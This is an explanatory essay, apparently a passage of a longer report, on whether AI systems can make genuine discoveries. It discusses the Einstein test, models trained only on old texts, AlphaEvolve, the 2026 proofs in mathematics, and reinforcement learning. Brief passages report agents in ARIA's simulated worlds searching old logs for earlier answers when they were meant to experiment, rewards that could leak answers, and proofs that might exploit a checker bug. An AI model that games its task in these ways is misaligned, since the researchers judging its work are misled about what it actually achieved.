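Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the neighbourhoods in trained networks, then used the theory to predict the picture each network would draw from a given sample of noise. On four sets of small images, the predictions typically accounted for about 90% to 96% of the variation. The theory also explains why the networks drew trousers with three legs. In the late stages of drawing, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so the network adds a leg in one part of the image without information about the other parts.

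The theory fits less well when a network also has attention, because attention lets distant parts of an image affect one another. For one such network, it accounted for a median of 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the theory of a perfect copier. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, and Kamb and Ganguli do not fully explain how. Language models and most current video generators rely heavily on attention, so they may not assemble mosaics of small patches.

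The proof about copying also concerns a model that fits a fixed training set perfectly. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once, and developers test them on text outside the training set, where a model that could only copy would do badly. Still, the theory weakens the argument from data, because networks that stayed within the span of their training patches produced pictures far from every training image.

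### Borrowed research ideas

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that experts miss borrowing when they aren't looking for it. They told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and search for the sources of 50 model-written proposals and papers. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using a slightly cheaper version of Si's method, and the other 14 were examples that earlier teams had chosen to publish.

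The experts found that 14% of the 50 documents matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step, and that another 10% took a large part of their method from two or three papers. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. The total is 24%, or 36% with the claims that nobody could confirm. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The system that generated the proposals had its own check for copying, which discarded about 1% of them.

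Two of the four examples that Si's team had published were among the confirmed cases, so an expert's impression of novelty is weak evidence that an idea is new. The study shows that borrowing was common and hard to spot. It doesn't show that models borrow more than researchers do, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't run the same aggressive search for borrowing on proposals by people, many of whom also reinvent or borrow methods. The study also used a 2024 model, and its experts all worked in language technology.

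### Theories that the data do not suggest

A third argument is that new theories start from guesses that neither data nor logic supplies. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case: metal expands when heated, so this rail will expand. *Induction* gets the rule from many cases. *Abduction* is guessing what would explain something surprising, such as a buckled rail.

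Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, applies this to general relativity. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that a current language model could plausibly have derived the theory from Einstein's assumptions. His argument that it could not have found the assumptions has roughly four premises:

1. The data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet, Vulcan.
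2. Deduction starts from assumptions, so it can't supply them.
3. Einstein found the key assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, by imagining the physical experience of falling or of standing in an accelerating box.
4. A language model has no physical experience to use in this way.

The first premise is a good objection to the view that invention is just data compression. Astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 after irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led them to look for it, so a sensible predictor might well have explained the irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. But physicists also knew that Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which conflicted with field theories of electromagnetism. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could plausibly find such a conflict in the literature.

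Much of Einstein's work on general relativity also recombined existing ideas. He wanted a field theory of gravity because Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had worked well. Marcel Grossmann identified Bernhard Riemann's mathematics of curvature as the right tool, and Max von Laue had already worked out the quantity that describes matter and energy in the equations. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration is the hardest part to explain as recombination, although it too connects known facts.

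The premise about physical experience needs more support. Zahavy treats ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, as tests of abduction. If they are, recent progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI systems, though not necessarily pure predictors, can do some abduction. In that case, his argument depends on the simulated physical sensation. But he allows that in mathematics the same jump may rest on abstract structures, so it is less clear why physics should require a body. He suggests that interactive world models such as Genie could supply the missing thought experiments.

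In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg stress action more than sensation. They discuss the Wright brothers, who believed in powered flight when much of the evidence and expert opinion was against it. The brothers broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, then built a wind tunnel to get the data they lacked. A predictor's estimates reflect the predominant view in existing text, so they would tend to match expert opinion. A user can prompt it to assume that flight is possible, but a pure predictor still can't build a wind tunnel to collect the missing data.

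The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by deriving them from data. If he is right, a theory's absence from the training data doesn't by itself mean a machine can't find it, since human inventors also found theories that were absent from what they had seen. Language models produce guesses, including many false ones, but it is a separate question whether they can criticise those guesses well enough to improve on them.

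### Recombination and selection in people

Human invention may also consist of recombination followed by selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that people think creatively by producing many variations without knowing which will succeed, then keeping the few that do. On this view, the critics are right that models recombine, but this does not separate models from human inventors.

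Almost any invention looks like a combination once somebody has explained it. The theory that invention is recombination is therefore useful only if the parts existed beforehand and some process could have picked out the right combination from a vast number of bad ones. Ludi had such a process, because it could test each new game by playing it against itself. AlphaGo used search to pick out good moves.

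Einstein and Grossmann's work shows how much can depend on choosing the right candidate. By 1913 they had a candidate very close to the final equations but rejected it because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent two more years on a worse theory, which failed to explain Mercury's orbit. In November 1915 he found that his revised equations gave the orbit correctly, and he completed the theory a week later. A pure predictor can write out a check like this if its calculations are reliable enough, but it can't make the astronomical observations the check depends on, so those must already be in its data.

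## The Einstein test and models trained only on old texts

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had suggested a similar test in March 2025, using discoveries too recent to be in models' training data to see whether the models could challenge what they were trained on.

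The test needs an early cut-off because today's models were trained on many accounts of relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study the human mind, cites earlier work in which prompting a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cut-off did not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bore only indirectly on the question.

### What physicists already knew in 1911

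The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had published the assumption that a gravitational field is equivalent to acceleration. In 1911 he used it to predict that starlight grazing the sun bends by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

A system with all the physics of 1911 would therefore start with the assumption that Zahavy thinks a language model could not have found. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. But Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do this, so passing the test wouldn't refute his claim. A cut-off before 1907 would test it better.

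The later date does make a pass easier to recognise. The finished theory predicts that the starlight bends by about 1.7 arcseconds, roughly twice Einstein's 1911 figure. If a system's equations gave that number, judges would not have to decide whether a vague statement about curved space counted as a discovery.

A test for special relativity would be harder to grade. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it. By 1904 his equations made practically the same measurable predictions as Einstein's. A model that arrived at Lorentz's theory would have explained the data without discovering relativity.

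### What a pass or a failure would show

Passing the test would be strong evidence that a machine can invent, but it might not show that prediction is enough. Hassabis spoke of a system, which could also include reinforcement learning and search. And if developers sampled a million answers from a pure predictor and physicists picked out the right one, the physicists would have done an important part of the work.

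A failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence, not AGI. Hassabis defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which includes Einstein's, so the test fits his definition. But a system could fail the test and still invent new and useful things, as many people do.

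Failing the Einstein test would mean little unless the system was already good at the ordinary physics of its period. Existing models trained on old texts are far from that.

### Talkie and the supply of old text

The largest such model by April 2026 was Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Recent language models are trained on more than ten trillion tokens. Einstein and many of the physicists he drew on published in German, so a mostly English collection lacks much of what he read.

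The old text is also of poor quality, because programs transcribed it from scanned pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

To measure how much training on old text hurt performance, the team trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

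*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several historical models on grade-school science. On the harder questions, where guessing gives about 25%, Talkie's base version scored 36% and a modern model less than a third of its size scored 52%. The questions' modern wording may account for some of the difference, but a model with Talkie's score has little chance of deriving general relativity, whatever prediction can achieve at a larger scale.

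Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better suited to the test, though still far less capable than the systems of 2026.

### Surprise at the future

Levine and colleagues also looked for signs that Talkie could anticipate later events. They took nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured the model's surprise in bits per byte, which is total surprise divided by text length. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

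Luo and colleagues found a similar rise when they gave historical models descriptions of events from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise, which suggests that the cut-offs mostly worked.

These figures alone don't measure foresight. A description of the moon landing might surprise Talkie because the event seems unlikely, or because the text contains unfamiliar names. A better measure would compare the model's surprise at what happened with its surprise at similarly worded events that didn't happen.

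### Learning Python from a few examples

Talkie's training text predates digital computers, so a programming test can show whether a model can use a notation it has never seen. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt and gave historical models 100 attempts at each new problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked.

The historical models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, Talkie wrote a decoder for a cipher that shifts each letter five places forward. The prompt contained the encoding function, and Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

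Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copied the example with small random changes could also produce this edit in 100 attempts. The scoring program, not the model, identified the attempt that worked.

They also propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Their April report contains no results from such tests.

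### How later knowledge gets in

Modern text can get into a collection of old books through a later introduction or footnotes, or because a library recorded the wrong date for a modern book. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but Talkie could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes than older ones, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

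Luo and colleagues found another source of leaks while training their own model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. A library may date a journal by the year the series began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. They traced what the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. A misdated physics journal would harm the Einstein test much more than a stray footnote, because it could contain years of articles on relativity.

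To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models about historical events from before and after the models' cut-offs. The lower figure in each range below counts answers that gave the right year and correct additional information. The higher figure also counts answers that gave correct additional information without the right year. All three models had been trained to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of old text | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
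|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weaker evidence than they seem that no later information leaked into the training text. GPT-1900 recalled few of the events it should have learned about, so it would probably fail to recall most later events even if its training text mentioned them. Larger models may reveal more leaks simply because they recall more of their training text.

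Modern knowledge can also enter when developers turn a predictor into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took Talkie's first practice questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier, smaller Talkie answered in lists like those on modern websites. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, asked the chat version for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format. It replied that somebody had generated one in 1860. A chatbot that makes things up like this could also produce an impressive sentence about light or gravity by luck.

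### GPT-1900 and the contradictions of old physics

Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for a 2026 project called Machina Mirabilis, which tests a model on the problems that led to modern physics. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the base model has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples and finally used reinforcement learning.

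In that last stage, the model receives observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain and has to reason out why. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Below a certain frequency, even very bright light releases none, which is hard to explain if light is only a wave. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. Other problems concern radioactive decay and the radiation from hot objects.

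Version 6 of the model reached a physics score of 0.58, and Hla lists version 11 as the best. He picked the point in version 6's training where the score peaked, so 0.58 is probably somewhat too high.

This version of GPT-1900 is not a pure predictor, because it was also trained with reinforcement learning. The experimenter can accidentally pass on the answer through the reward. If the reward favours explanations that resemble modern physics, the model can learn to produce them without working them out from the observations. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Modern ideas could have entered at that stage even if the original 22 billion tokens contained none.

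Choosing the observations also gives away part of the discovery. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises this objection to rediscovery experiments in general, because their designers know what they are looking for and may build that knowledge into the data or its presentation. Giving a model a list of observations that old physics can't explain narrows its search, whereas physicists in 1900 had to decide which of many puzzles mattered.

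Several physicists think machines are worst at identifying the problem to solve. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI in physics has moved from searching for equations towards systems that predict very accurately but offer little theoretical understanding. They think AI still lacks the ability to pose the right questions or invent principles to guide a new theory. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a comment article in *Nature*, makes a similar point about "taste", using the example of Einstein, who began special relativity after noticing a contradiction between classical mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light. GPT-1900 is given the contradictions and doesn't have to notice them itself.

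### Disguising known discoveries

Researchers can avoid training a new model by hiding a discovery's identity from an existing one. *AInstein*, a 2025 workshop abstract by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, described turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the usual terminology. The full study instead uses 1,214 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference.

Mishra and colleagues used one language model to rewrite each paper's abstract as a problem without the solution, and another to propose a solution and revise it in response to criticism. They report that the models solved over 70% of the problems, as judged by a language model, but matched the published method less than 19% of the time. In a separate blind study, 20 researchers compared the model's proposals with the published ones. When they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better 73.5%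 of the time. However, the judges rated written proposals without testing whether they worked.

Mishra and colleagues take the low match rate as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers. That is plausible, since many machine-learning problems have more than one workable solution. But this is a much weaker test than Hassabis's, because the models have modern knowledge and someone else has already found the problem and stated it clearly. The models also did badly when a solution required an analogy from another field, as when general relativity drew on Riemann's geometry.

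Renaming the terms in a famous discovery may not stop a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to tell a new interpretation from a rival explanation in five cases, three of them historical. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the cases had their real names, but only 48% when the researchers had renamed everything, about the same as guessing (50%). Even then, it got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognised the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever the symbols were called.

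### Discoveries in invented worlds

Experimenters can avoid both old texts and famous formulas by inventing the laws that an AI has to discover. The British government's research and invention agency, ARIA (2026), has tested AI agents this way in simulated worlds. Information still leaked in early runs, when agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked for previous attempts instead of working out the laws from new experiments.

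Designers can make invented worlds small enough for today's systems and can create new ones as often as they like. But they also guarantee that each world has a rule to find. By contrast, nobody in 1911 could be sure that the oddity in Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity rather than another planet.

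## New results from current systems and what produced them

Since 2025, AI systems have found things that nobody knew, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A system that finds the laws of an invented world has only rediscovered what the inventor already knew. None of the systems behind the new results relies on prediction alone, so for each result we have to separate the contribution of prediction from those of reinforcement learning, search, checkers and people.

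### AlphaEvolve's loop

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the easiest to take apart. It looks for a computer program that scores well on a goal somebody can measure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that imitates natural selection:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate.
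2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best programs join the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

The collection also has to stay varied, or the search would settle on one approach too early. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to do this: evolving several separate groups of programs side by side, or keeping the best program of each kind, for example of each length.

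AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the grid because the same method works on blocks within blocks. For a 1,024×1,024 grid, applying it at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications (about 255 million) instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million).

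An ordinary numerical search program found the 48-multiplication method after the language model rewrote parts of it, such as how it chose its starting points and measured its errors. The evaluator ran each version several times and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached. DeepMind's original report, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), shows that results got worse when the team made the model keep changing the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when the team used only a small language model. So reusing earlier successes and the model's skill at programming both mattered.

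According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what to ask for only after seeing early results.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

AlphaEvolve needs a score that can improve gradually, but a proof is either right or wrong. Developers mostly check proofs with the program Lean, which verifies the logic but not whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published.

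Companies also choose which successes to announce. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many such failures there were.

The research organisation Epoch AI designed a benchmark that records failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. It could run code, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it received no human guidance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath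 Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but solved two other problems in only one of three attempts. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, and 63 problems remained unsolved.

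The score probably understates how often Astra could find the idea of a proof, because translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

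Seventeen of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of proofs, which a newer model produced without Epoch's spending limit. The benchmark therefore became much easier within two months, but we can't tell how much of that came from a better model and how much from a larger search.

### Ten thousand agents and a swirling fluid

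OpenAI had used the newer model in September on a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force stirs the fluid. The prize rules permit such a force.

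OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff and software found the proof. Staff assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem about fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them this solution and used another program to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, half as much text as Talkie's training collection. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

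The agents also started from a good human idea, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built flows from infinitely many smooth layers that together reach infinite speed. But the total force the layers needed wasn't smooth, so their result didn't meet the prize's conditions. The agents found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

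How the agents came to this approach is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using it with AI help on related equations, and OpenAI began its project after hearing rumours of their work. Live Science reports that Buckmaster wrote that he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He had also kept drafts in OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from the drafts. In any case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method was already published, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

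### What outsiders have checked

On 11 September the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The Lean check makes an error in the formal proof very unlikely, but the written proof is less certain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues argue that the two proofs don't correspond. If they are right, the Lean proof can still be correct, but mathematicians can't rely on it when they study the paper.

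In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so people steered the model much less than in the Navier–Stokes project. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean checks on many of the results, including whether the formal statement matches the problem and whether the proof exploits a bug.

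On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers on it, and a day later they certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. At first nobody could fully check this second proof, because they hadn't released a file of numbers that a key step depends on.

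### Known tools or new ideas

The Navier–Stokes proof looks like exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. People had invented the method and knew which obstacle remained, and the agents got past it. The agents still achieved more than most mathematicians who worked on the problem. But mathematicians had learned little from the proof by late September, according to Brumfiel (2026), *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

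The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the critics. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's description of the proof fits a new connection better. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method needs something like differentiation, which whole numbers don't have. The new proof imitates it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

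Alpöge says that he steered the work towards this approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's contributions was the length of the chain, √X transformations for a sum over the numbers up to X. The idea of chaining them came from a simpler problem the two had studied together, so it is hard to divide the credit. Claude had months of guidance from an expert who could recognise a promising direction, and every proposed step had to pass a check in Lean.

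It may take years to find out whether the proof contains a new concept. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked it last of three results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered all of it and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). He compared Alpöge to someone who has found the right volume in a library of every possible book.

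The comparison holds in one respect, because a checker can verify a proof without anyone understanding it. But pulling books off shelves at random would not find a 17-million-line proof. Whatever selected the few useful steps from the enormous number of useless ones had to be very good at judging mathematics, and it relied mostly on existing mathematics. These results refute the claim that AI systems can only restate known results or combine them in obvious ways. They don't yet show that a system has introduced a basic concept of its own, and no system has produced the new theory of physics that Hassabis asked for.

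### Discoveries that no program can check

According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The *New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude could have contributed anything from the decisive insight to a restatement of what the group had told it. The best evidence of who had the idea would be the full record of the researchers' prompts and Claude's replies, since laboratory tests can only show whether the enzymes work.

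Research on AI itself has the same difficulty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

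Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the split between engineering and research makes sense, because an agent finds out within seconds whether its code runs, while no program can check whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer would interest anyone.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

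Proofs and programs also suit reinforcement learning, because a checker can reward every success automatically, as TechSpot notes. So the models that do best in mathematics have been trained with a lot of it. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using the ones it learned from prediction.

They usually test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

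pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. For example, if two of four attempts succeeded, only one of the six possible pairs contains both failures, so the estimated pass@2 is 5/6.

Suppose a base model, which has learned only to predict text, has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. The table shows the average pass@k.

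| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained versions were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also gave fairly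 high probability to the solutions that the trained versions wrote, so they could already have produced those solutions.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du went further in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) and got much of the benefit without any training. They raised the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, the fourth power turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two answers into about 0.84 and 0.16. Sampling from a base model this way took far more computation than ordinary sampling, but it nearly matched reinforcement learning on several tests and sometimes beat it.

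### Objections to the many-attempts test

A base model with hundreds of attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, and guessing can't explain their results in programming. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only AIME answers that another language model judged to have correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even when both had many attempts.

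The result may also depend on how long the training lasts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved in any of its attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, pass@k at large k fell, as Yue's results would predict. However, the starting model had already learned to imitate the solutions of a larger reasoning model, so it wasn't a plain base model.

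Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a language model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model became much better at chains of three or more functions, which it had never practised. Training it to predict correct solutions to the same two-function problems didn't have this effect. So reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability to combine skills it already had.

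Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reconciled many of these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems at the edge of what a model could already do. It could also help a model apply a skill in another setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

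A calculation shows why the edge matters. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much from it. Suppose it first practises on two-step problems, which it solves once in a hundred attempts, until it gets each step right 90% of the time. It will then solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. Training has only sharpened steps the model could already take, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. But nobody outside the companies can run these comparisons on the models that produced the proofs of 2026, and the published experiments use much smaller ones.

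### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think the balance will shift much further towards reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has used up most of the high-quality human data, and that this data can't contain new theorems and technologies because they lie beyond what people already understand. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from what happens, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or an exam result.

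Silver and Sutton's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then produced about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and learning from whether Lean accepted each attempt. They also make a historical argument that resembles the Einstein test. A model that imitated human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits, and one that imitated the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the next by making predictions, running experiments and changing their principles when the results didn't fit.

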